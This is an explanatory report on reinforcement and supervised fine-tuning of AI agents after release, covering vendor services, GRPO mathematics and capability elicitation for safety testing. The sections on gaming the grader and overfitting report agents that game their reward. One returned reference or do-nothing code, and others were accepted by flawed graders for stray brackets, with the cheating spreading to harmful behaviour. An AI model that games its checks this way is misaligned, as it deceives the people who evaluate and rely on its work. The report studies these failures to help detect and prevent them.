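# Fine-tuning after release as a way to raise AI agent performance

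## What fine-tuning changes after release, and who can do it

A large language model is a computer program whose weights, billions of numbers, determine which text it produces for a given input. The developer sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, it adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In post-training, it adjusts them again, using example conversations and scored tasks, until the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. The developer can then release a closed model, keeping the weights on its own machines and selling access over the internet, or an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and train it.

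After a company releases a model, people outside the company can keep improving its performance. They can write better software around it, or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change. Both routes matter to AI safety because developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, before release. The results describe the model as the testers used it, so they may not apply once a customer gets much better performance out of the same model. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Fine-tuning is one of the more laborious kinds of elicitation, and the number of people who can fine-tune a leading closed model fell sharply in 2026.

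### One refund request, handled three ways

Most of the interest is in agents, which are models running in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and puts the result into the model's input, and the model writes its next step. The prompts, tools and control code that make the loop work are the harness, which some authors call a scaffold.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent has to find the order, check the delivery date against the returns policy, and then either pay the refund or pass the case to staff. The first version succeeds in six cases out of ten, and most of the failures happen because the agent pays before checking the policy.

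The shop can change the harness. It can state the rule more firmly in the prompt, add a tool that returns the number of days since delivery, or write code that blocks the payment call until the policy has been looked up. These changes affect what goes into the model or what happens to its output. The weights stay as the developer released them, so the shop can later use its harness with another company's model after some rewriting.

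Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. The shop collects a few hundred transcripts in which its own staff or a stronger model handled a refund correctly, tool calls included. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token of a good transcript, given everything before it. In symbols, it lowers the sum over t of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the customer's request and the y's are the tokens of the transcript. Afterwards the model tends to look up the policy first, as in the examples, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. Because the examples are all successes, they contain little about how a case goes wrong. Microsoft made roughly this argument in December 2025 when it promoted a reinforcement method for agents. It said that copying correct behaviour is not enough, because a model also has to learn which lines of reasoning end in success.

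For reinforcement fine-tuning, the shop supplies refund requests and a grader instead of transcripts. The grader is a program or model that scores each attempt. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, defines the method as training in which a programmable grader replaces fixed correct answers and the algorithm shifts the model's weights towards outputs that score well. The goal is to raise the average score of the model's own attempts. For the refund agent, the grader might give full marks when the right amount went to the right customer, and partial marks when the agent at least read the policy before acting.

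Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning need different training files. In the format Microsoft (2026) prescribes, a supervised example ends with the answer the model should imitate, while a reinforcement example ends with the user's message, with the reference answer in a separate field for the grader.

A fine-tuned model still needs its harness, including its tools, and the tools available during training shape what it can learn. Microsoft's advice for agents includes an example similar to the refund desk. An agent that is supposed to hand difficult cases to a person needs a tool to check whether that person is available, as well as a tool to hand the case over. Without the first tool, the model can't learn when to hand a case over. Microsoft also tells customers to get the best performance they can from system prompts before they train anything, and not to use reinforcement fine-tuning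 if they only want a different tone.

A rule in the harness applies only where the shop's code applies it, while a change to the weights affects the model everywhere it is used. Training the model on refunds can therefore also change how it answers unrelated questions.

### Who controls the data, the algorithm and the weights

What the shop can do in practice depends on who holds the weights and who runs the training. The market offers three arrangements.

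| Kind of access | Training data | Algorithm | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider trains its closed model for the customer | The customer supplies it; the provider may screen it | The provider's own; the customer writes the grader and picks a few settings | The provider keeps them and sells private access |
| A provider trains an open-weight model for the customer | The customer supplies it under the provider's terms | The provider's on some services, the customer's on others | Some services only run them for the customer; others allow a download |
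| The customer trains an open-weight model on its own hardware | The customer's alone | The customer's choice | The customer keeps them |

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model never handles its weights. At OpenAI, a customer can upload up to 50,000 training examples, though the company suggests starting with a few dozen to a few hundred. Before training begins, an automated screen checks the file, a step OpenAI attributes to product safety. OpenAI then samples several answers to each prompt, runs the customer's grader on them and updates the weights, all on its own machines. The customer gets back the name of a new model. VentureBeat reported when the service opened that customers deploy their private versions through OpenAI's API, the interface that outside software uses to call the company's models. OpenAI can therefore reject the data or switch off the resulting model.

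Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the limits on customers who fine-tune there. A grader can compare text, get a score from another model, or run Python code that the customer wrote. The Python code gets one processor core, two minutes and no network connection, so a grader for the refund agent could not log in to the shop's order system to check whether the money went out. The shop would have to write the expected outcome into the training data instead. Microsoft also has a grader that calls an outside server, but only in private preview. Foundry pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further spending limit.

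Hosted training of open-weight models can look much the same from the customer's side. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, the customer uploads prompts and deploys a scoring function. Bedrock generates attempts at the prompts, sends them to the function and updates the weights with the GRPO algorithm. The customer sets the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate. Amazon promises to keep the data inside its cloud and not to use it to train the models it offers there. The customer calls the finished model through Bedrock and pays by the token.

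Amazon's example trains gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on school mathematics problems. The average reward rose from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 by the middle of the 67-step run. This mainly shows that the training setup works. The reward was measured during training, and solving a word problem with one numerical answer is very different from an agent's work of looking up orders and moving money.

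Tinker gives the customer much more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, launched it in October 2025. The customer chooses the algorithm and writes the training loop in Python, with separate calls for computing an update, applying it and sampling text. The company runs those calls on its own GPUs. At launch, customers could train models from the open-weight Llama and Qwen families. They can download the result, a small set of extra weights used with the open base model.

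A customer that fine-tunes on its own hardware controls the whole process. No provider can screen its data, limit what its grader may do, or retire its model. The shop could run its grader overnight against a full copy of its order system, for as many attempts as it can afford. But the customer needs GPUs and engineers who can keep a training run stable, and it can use only open-weight models, which as a group trail the best closed ones.

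A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b on a cloud service and later loses that service can download the same base model and repeat the training elsewhere with the same data and grader. This isn't possible with a closed model once its provider retires it, a problem OpenAI's customers will soon face.

### OpenAI's service, from preview to closure

OpenAI's public reinforcement fine-tuning will have lasted about seventeen months. It began as an alpha programme for selected partners, which Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* dates to December 2024. General release followed in May 2025 on o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that customers could now train the reasoning of OpenAI's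 o-series models for the first time. Thomson Reuters had already used the preview for legal document analysis. Only organisations that OpenAI had verified could use the general release, and the company planned to widen access later.

In June 2026, o4-mini was still the only reasoning model OpenAI listed for fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning, users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* counted only the GPT-4.1 variants, which date from April 2025.

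The withdrawal came in steps. The dates are in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- 22 April 2026: OpenAI announced that it would shut down o4-mini, together with every version that customers had fine-tuned from it, on 23 October.
- 7 May 2026: OpenAI stopped taking training jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- 2 July 2026: it stopped taking them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
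- 23 October 2026: o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions go offline. So do GPT-4.1 nano and the models that customers trained from it.
- 6 January 2027: the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

For agents, the October date matters more than the January date, which gets most of the attention, as in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum thread in which a customer quoted the company's email. On this schedule, o4-mini is the only reasoning model that an existing customer can still train at OpenAI, and only until 23 October 2026, provided the customer has kept using its tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini continues until January, but reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ends about eleven weeks before the platform closes. OpenAI has since published a guide for moving software to GPT-6 and has left the fine-tuning notice in place.

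On 23 October, the shop with a refund agent on a tuned o4-mini loses access to the trained weights, which it never held, but keeps its harness, training data and grader. OpenAI recommends replacing the model with GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model that the shop cannot train. With a good harness, the newer model may well handle refunds better than the tuned o4-mini did, but the shop will have to test that. OpenAI says that "in some cases" customers can buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date.

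In 2025 OpenAI was still comparing a standard GPT model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one. A year later, its email to developers cited its newest models as the reason it was ending fine-tuning. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, presented this argument under the heading "Frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning". Customers on the forum had other theories, mainly that OpenAI wanted to save money or needed the GPUs. These explanations could all be true, and no public evidence settles how much each mattered. There was still demand for fine-tuning, since Microsoft made fine-tuning of a stronger OpenAI model a commercial offering in the same month.

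### What the public can still train

For much of 2026, Microsoft was expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI was closing its own. In February Microsoft advertised that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. In April it opened o4-mini training in 13 regions at lower prices, with more regions to follow. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to what it calls gated general availability, which means the service carries commercial guarantees but each customer needs approval. Days later, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) offered reinforcement learning on a company's own data and processes, run inside that company's compliance boundary.

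Foundry is also restricting access to fine-tuning, at least for new customers. Microsoft ties training to the life of the base model, and in its June 2026 schedule it planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October and o4-mini on 16 October. Existing customers can keep training o4-mini until at least 16 April 2027 and can run the resulting models until 16 October 2027, almost a year longer than OpenAI's own customers can. Companies that join after mid-October can't use either model, unless Microsoft has changed the dates since June.

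| Model | Who can train it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6, GPT-5.6 | No public service at OpenAI or on Foundry |
| GPT-5 | Customers that Microsoft has approved, by reinforcement fine-tuning on Foundry |
| o4-mini | At OpenAI, active existing customers until 23 October; on Foundry, newcomers until 16 October and existing customers into 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | At OpenAI, active existing customers until 6 January 2027; on Foundry, newcomers until 14 October and existing customers into 2027 |
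| Nova (Amazon's closed models) | Bedrock customers; reinforcement fine-tuning since December 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Bedrock customers, or anyone with suitable hardware |

Nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune its current flagship models, such as GPT-5.6. Invited customers can still fine-tune GPT-5, an August 2025 model that has several successors. Because access is by invitation, outsiders can see little of what those customers achieve.

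Other developers' offerings differ in detail. Anthropic opened one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to customer fine-tuning through Bedrock in 2024. In June 2026, Microsoft's Foundry catalogue included much larger Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, but Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models listed only OpenAI models. Google is the most likely exception to the pattern. In 2025 its Vertex AI cloud service offered supervised fine-tuning of the Gemini 2.5 models, including Pro, then its flagship. Which Gemini models customers can train in October 2026 remains unclear from that offer, but OpenAI's retreat can't be assumed to extend to every large developer.

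For most people who want to train an agent by reinforcement, this leaves open-weight models, and the managed services have started with smaller ones. The two that Amazon added to Bedrock in February 2026 have about 20 billion and 32 billion weights. In May, Microsoft offered supervised fine-tuning, in preview, for four open-weight models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights. The same month, it added two much stronger open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi 2.6, to Foundry's catalogue as models to run. A team that wants to train a model that strong has to look for a more specialised service or find the hardware itself.

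## How reinforcement fine-tuning trains an agent

Reinforcement fine-tuning works by trial and error, and the procedure is much the same on OpenAI's machines, on Bedrock or on a team's own GPUs. For the refund agent, one round goes like this:

1. The training software draws a batch of refund requests from the task set.
2. The current model attempts each request several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, with its tool calls and their results, is a rollout.
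3. The grader scores every rollout.
4. The software updates the weights so that rollouts that beat the others on the same request become more likely.
5. At intervals, the software runs the model on requests it doesn't train on and records the score.

The updated model then makes the attempts for the next round, which can number in the thousands. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that used 512 mathematics problems per round and 16 attempts at each, so the model wrote 8,192 solutions before its weights changed. OpenAI's guide includes the log of a much smaller job, in which one round took about twelve minutes, with nearly four spent generating the rollouts and nearly seven computing the update.

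The average score in that log was 0.42 on the training tasks and 0.68 on the validation tasks, which the model doesn't train on. OpenAI tells customers to watch the validation score, because the training score varies as each round uses different tasks. Its service saves a copy of the model at every validation step and keeps the three with the best validation scores. Because the best copy is chosen by its validation score, that score slightly overstates its performance. A fair final figure needs another set of held-out tasks that weren't used to choose the copy.

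### The mathematics of one update

Training tries to raise the average score of the model's own rollouts:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a task, y for a rollout on that task, R(x, y) for the grader's score, and E for the average over tasks and rollouts. The grader may be a test script or another model, so the software can't calculate directly how a small change in the weights would change the score. The policy gradient gets round this by using the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions):

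∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The symbol π is the probability the model gives to a token, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The sum covers only the tokens the model wrote. It excludes tool results, which are also part of the rollout, because the shop's software produced them.

Supervised fine-tuning also raises log-probabilities, but in reinforcement fine-tuning the model generates the training text itself, and each rollout has a weight that depends on its score.

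Raw scores make poor weights. A score of 1 on an easy request, which almost every rollout earns, would push as hard as a score of 1 on a difficult one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Bedrock uses, compares each rollout with the others on the same task. It replaces the score with an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the score of rollout i, μ is the mean score of its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are.

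Suppose the agent attempts the broken-kettle request eight times and succeeds twice, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two successes more likely and those of the six failures less likely, and each success pulls three times as hard as each failure. (This follows the definition of σ in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes σ, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

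If only one rollout in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each success would have received about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. GRPO gives the most weight to rollouts whose outcome is unusual for the task, which matters later for cheating.

Two mechanisms keep a round from changing the model too much. The first limits how far each token's probability can move, since the software usually makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts. It tracks the ratio between the token's new probability and its probability at the time of the rollout, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. *DAPO* points out that this holds back rare choices the most, since a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in a round. It therefore raises the upper limit to 28%. The second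 mechanism, the KL penalty, penalises the model for drifting away from the original model. *DAPO* drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

### Why rare success stalls learning

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail scores, only groups with both successes and failures contribute to the update.

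When a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 rollouts and a 5% success rate, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. With a 0.1% success rate, it falls to 1.6%, so a team would need about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, for each group the model can learn from. That may be practical for a mathematics problem, but it usually isn't for an agent that spends minutes and makes dozens of tool calls on each attempt.

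*DAPO* avoids useless groups by sampling extra problems and discarding those the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Adding this step raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the changes it lists. Filtering can't help if the model never solves any of the problems.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested that case with a small model and a path-finding puzzle. The model had to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long, and it never succeeded at the start of training. They tried a GRPO variant and three methods meant for scarce rewards, including two that score intermediate steps, but success stayed at zero with all four. The two step-scoring methods judge a step by whether later rollouts from that point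 succeed, so with no successes they had nothing to measure. All four methods worked on a smaller graph, where the model began with about 20% success. When the training data also included an equal number of mid-sized puzzles that the model could sometimes solve, it reached about 85% on the hard graphs with no change to the algorithm.

Partial credit can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), plain GRPO stagnated on tasks where no rollout passed every test. A warm-up phase that scored the share of tests passed gave the model a signal to learn from. Full passes stayed below 1% during this phase, but the model later learned to solve the tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has gained an ability or only uses one it already had.

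*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that GRPO did not improve a web-browsing agent on tasks it had already mastered. The experimenters then kept the same harness, reward and training recipe but switched to ten tasks where the agent's single most likely answer failed but random sampling sometimes succeeded. Success rose from 20% to 42% in the best configuration.

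OpenAI's conditions for its service mostly follow from this arithmetic. The model must already succeed at the task some of the time, and its scores must vary. OpenAI says the method won't be useful if the model gets the lowest or highest possible score before training.

OpenAI also wants qualified experts, working independently with the same information as the model, to agree on the answers. When they don't, the reference answer is one person's opinion, and training penalizes rollouts that reached another defensible answer. If two careful people often disagree, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises customers to add context or split the task into clearer parts.

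Finally, a model should rarely be able to earn a reward by guessing. If the refund agent only has to answer yes or no, about half of its blind guesses will be right. In a group with four lucky guesses out of eight, each lucky rollout gets an advantage of +1, and training reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. Asking for the exact amount and the policy clause that applies makes lucky guesses much rarer. An unbalanced task set causes a similar problem. If nine in ten requests deserve a refund, a model that approves every request scores 0.9.

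### Live tools and the customer's own grader

In OpenAI's ordinary service, a grader can score the tool calls that a model writes, but the model can't use the tools during training and respond to the results. At conferences in 2025, OpenAI staff presented a version for agents called Agent RFT. It could train GPT-5, and they offered it through account managers. Zi and Hang, in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, said it was the first time OpenAI had let models interact with the outside world during training.

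The customer puts its tools on a server that OpenAI can reach over the internet. When the model writes a tool call during a rollout, OpenAI sends the call to that server and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. When the rollout ends, OpenAI sends the final answer to a grader that the customer also hosts, and the grader returns a number. Every call from one rollout carries the same identifier, so the customer's system can record what the agent did and grade the whole attempt. The shop could use this setup to check a test copy of its order system and see whether the money reached the right customer, which Foundry's Python grader can't do.

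The customer has to give each rollout its own copy of the environment, because otherwise one rollout could refund an order that another was about to look up. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran a separate virtual machine for every rollout, according to AI Engineer's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, an annotated transcript of one of the talks. Some customers use imitation tools when the real ones are unsafe to use in training. Hang thought this worked for teaching a model to write well-formed tool calls, but doubted it would work for tasks like searching a knowledge base, where the agent has to learn to reason from the results.

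To demonstrate reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI adapted FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, by removing the hint about which report to read. The agent had to find the right one among about 2,800 documents using three tools (search, list files and read a file) and at most ten calls. The answers are numbers, but OpenAI used a language model as the grader because exact matching marked correct answers wrong when their units or formatting differed.

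The grader can also penalize a rollout for taking too many steps. In an example from the talk, a rollout that reached an eleventh tool call scored −1, and one that finished within the ten-call limit scored 0.7. Several customers reported that their agents took fewer steps after training.

Customers who tuned GPT-5 through Agent RFT are due to lose their models on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI shuts down the base model.

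### How one score reaches many steps

An agent may take thirty steps and get one score at the end. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps contributed to that score. GRPO uses a crude method, which *Self-Credit* (2026) describes as giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, notices, opens the right one and issues the correct refund, training reinforces the mistaken lookup along with everything else.

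This can still work, because the errors tend to cancel across rollouts. Suppose that in the eight attempts at the kettle request, the agent read the returns policy first in four, including both successes. The advantages for reading the policy are then two of +1.73 and two of −0.58, which add up to about +2.3. The advantages for skipping it are four of −0.58, or about −2.3 in total. Suppose the agent also opened with an apology in four rollouts, one of which succeeded. The advantages for apologizing are one of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which add up to about zero. Training therefore pushes the agent towards reading the policy and has little net effect on whether it apologizes.

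Real groups of rollouts are rarely this clear-cut. If a harmless habit happens to appear in both successes, training reinforces it, and only more rollouts will correct it. Longer tasks contain more steps that can be reinforced just because they were part of a successful rollout. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even though the odds of success change as the agent makes progress.

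Several methods therefore estimate credit for individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step-level credit with whole-rollout credit, and reports the highest average success among the methods it compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. The models were small, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. In Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle, the method that scored each step needed fewer rounds than the GRPO variant once the model had some success, but each round took about five times as long. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) argues instead that GRPO's trouble with agents may come from similarity between training samples and not from how it shares out credit.

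### Imitation, and training a small set of added weights

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. A transcript of 2,000 tokens gives the model a target for every token, while a rollout of the same length gives it a single score. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't require running tools or a grader during training. Zi and Hang recommended it for predictable jobs such as classification, summarising and matching a style, and recommended reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks where the model has to work out many steps itself.

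Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning work well in sequence. If training on a few hundred good transcripts raises an agent's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%, which makes reinforcement practical. The web-browsing agent had supervised training before its GRPO runs.

Either method can change all of a model's weights or train a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to train added weights. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes one of these matrices, W, and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072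 numbers, less than 1% as many.

LoRA cuts the memory that training needs, because the software stores gradients only for the added weights. Training produces a small file called an adapter, the kind that Tinker's customers download. LoRA reduces the resources each update needs but doesn't add information to the training signal, so an adapter learns as little from a group of eight failures as a full model does.

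### Gaming the grader

Training raises the score the grader gives the agent, whether or not the agent's work gets better. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

Mako, an OpenAI customer, trained GPT-5 to write fast programs for graphics chips, and early in training the agent found ways to score well without writing them. It returned the reference code it was supposed to improve on, or programs that did nothing. Mako's engineers read the rollouts and found seven kinds of cheating. They added a second model that gave a score of zero to any attempt that used one of them, and a check that the new program existed and ran.

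Training with a flawed grader can eliminate nearly all of a model's correct answers. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO used only 320 training responses to raise the share of answers that a flawed grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model already exploited the grader in 56% of its answers when GRPO began, so the result shows how fast cheating spreads but gives little evidence of how often it arises.

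Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied which tricks for fooling a grader a model learns in training. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models as graders, some of which accept nonsense such as a lone curly bracket as a correct answer. Before the main training, they planted 14 such tricks in the model at low rates. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model used it by how often the grader accepted it. In a round of 256 attempts, a trick used 2% of the time and accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards on average, while one used 0.2% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns about half a reward. Cheating took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest product.

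Cheating took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group and so gets the very large advantage that GRPO gives to a lone success. This is a problem for anyone fine-tuning an agent, because the tasks the model mostly fails are also the ones with the most to gain. The model almost never produced these tricks by itself, however, and the control runs without planted tricks showed no cheating in 300 rounds. But a more capable agent with thirty tools has many more ways to cheat than a small model writing out an answer.

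Partial credit makes a grader easier to game. OpenAI recommends smooth scores over pass-or-fail ones, and they help when success is rare. But when Cosine, which builds coding agents for large companies, gave its agent points for trying, the agent improved its style and tone instead of its code. GRPO's formula suggests one reason. If all eight rollouts fail but three receive 0.2 for tidiness, dividing by the standard deviation gives those three an advantage of +1.29, the same as if they had fully succeeded. OpenAI describes its own update only as a policy gradient, so its service may behave differently. Cosine switched to giving no reward unless the code passed its tests, and judged style only after that. It then needed more compute for larger batches, so that each would contain some successes.

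### Overfitting and lost skills

A model can also learn its training tasks too narrowly. OpenAI warns customers that a tuned model may have overfitted even when its validation score looks good, and tells them to check its behaviour on a representative set of prompts before using it. Prakash and Buvanesh saw a similar problem when they mixed their hard ten-branch puzzles with two-branch ones. The model learned to try two branches and then answer, so it solved the easy half and none of the hard half, and the average training score settled near 0.5. This isn't strictly overfitting, because the hard puzzles were also in the training set, but a refund agent trained mostly on simple cases could learn the same kind of shortcut.

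Stopping earlier helps in some cases. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early, as the model learned to get higher scores by adding stray brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this, as did the paper's own method of penalising steep gradients.

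Training can also destroy skills the model already had. In the web-browsing experiments, GRPO at moderate and high learning rates (larger steps per update) reduced the agent's success rate on some tasks to zero. At a low learning rate, the agent kept roughly the performance it had after supervised training. The experiments covered only one small model and web tasks, so they don't show how much a large model tuned for refunds would lose at, say, translation. A team would have to test for that separately, because a grader that scores only refunds can't detect the loss.

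Side effects can also include new bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained on harmless forms of cheating went on to cheat in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully on unrelated tasks.

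## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one

A fine-tuned agent often succeeds at tasks that the original model failed. Fine-tuning reveals an ability if the original model could already do the task but rarely did, and adds one if no reasonable prompt or practical number of attempts would have led the original model to succeed. The difference matters for testing before release, because testers can find a hidden ability with enough prompts and attempts, but they can't observe an added one until someone does the fine-tuning.

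Both parts of the definition need a limit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) calls a prompt reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

The number of attempts needs a limit because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write every correct answer, and fine-tuning could never add anything. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as within a model's reach only if its chance of success is above a stated threshold. Most researchers estimate reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Even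 a large k can miss a rare success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row (0.99⁶⁴).

### Three failures of the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent works out the right refund but refuses to pay it, because the developer trained the model to be careful with other people's money. If the agent pays when the prompt is reworded, or in one attempt out of twenty, it can already do the job, so fine-tuning that stops the refusals reveals an ability.

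A misused tool is harder to classify. The shop's delivery-date tool might expect order numbers with a two-letter prefix that the agent keeps leaving off. If a paragraph of documentation in the prompt solves this, the model could already use such tools and only lacked instructions. But if the tool needs eight calls in a fixed order, and the agent never completes them in hundreds of attempts even with the documentation, training that enables it to do so has added an ability.

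Now suppose the shop gave kettles from one promotion a 60-day return period, and the model has never seen that rule. No prompt can draw the rule out of the model, but a prompt can state it, which does the same job as the dictionary. Fine-tuning on the rule would also add the knowledge, but a line in the prompt costs far less, so an ability that fine-tuning adds can sometimes be added another way. Counting attempts can also mislead here, since the agent may guess "60 days" once in fifty tries without knowing the rule.

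### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts at a long agent task, but they can read the transcripts of failed runs and judge which failures would disappear with more work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote guidelines for making that judgement, with GPT-4 as the example of a reference model. The guidelines sort failures into three types.

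| Type | One of METR's examples | What fine-tuning should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | The agent refuses on ethical grounds | Remove it on nearly all tasks, with little training data |
| Real failure | The agent reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept | Uncertain; there is no obvious fix |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it on the chosen tasks, possibly at the expense of others |

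METR tells evaluators to fix every spurious failure, even on the final test tasks, or count the run as a success. For real failures, evaluators should try more training or a better harness on separate practice tasks, then accept any failures that remain in the test. They may handle tradeoff failures either way, fixing them during the test as if they were spurious or working on them beforehand and accepting those that remain.

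Outsiders probably have their best opportunity in tradeoffs that the developer can't make. A developer sells one model for many purposes, so it can't make the model hasty on every task to suit customers with short ones. A shop that only handles refunds can accept a hasty model because it doesn't need its agent to do a week of research.

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures doesn't exactly match the distinction between revealing an ability and adding one. If an agent fails because it doesn't know today's date, METR calls the failure spurious, since adding one line to every prompt fixes it. METR calls the failure real if the agent lacks a fact that only one task needs. The model is missing knowledge in both cases, but METR classifies failures by how easily and how widely a fix works, because it wants to estimate what other people could get the model to do with moderate effort.

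METR described the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested experimentally whether the three types behave as it expected.

### Whether reinforcement finds new solutions

Researchers have measured the difference most thoroughly on reasoning problems without tools. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and several sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model scored about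 nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

In another of their runs, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. The trained model produced its usual solutions more often and some of its rare correct ones even less often than before.

With that many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues took 25 school mathematics questions that the original model solved less than 5% of the time and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the questions, at least one correct answer came from correct reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

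*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It compared 20 published reinforcement-trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. It split each change in score into three parts: finishing the answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing each one.

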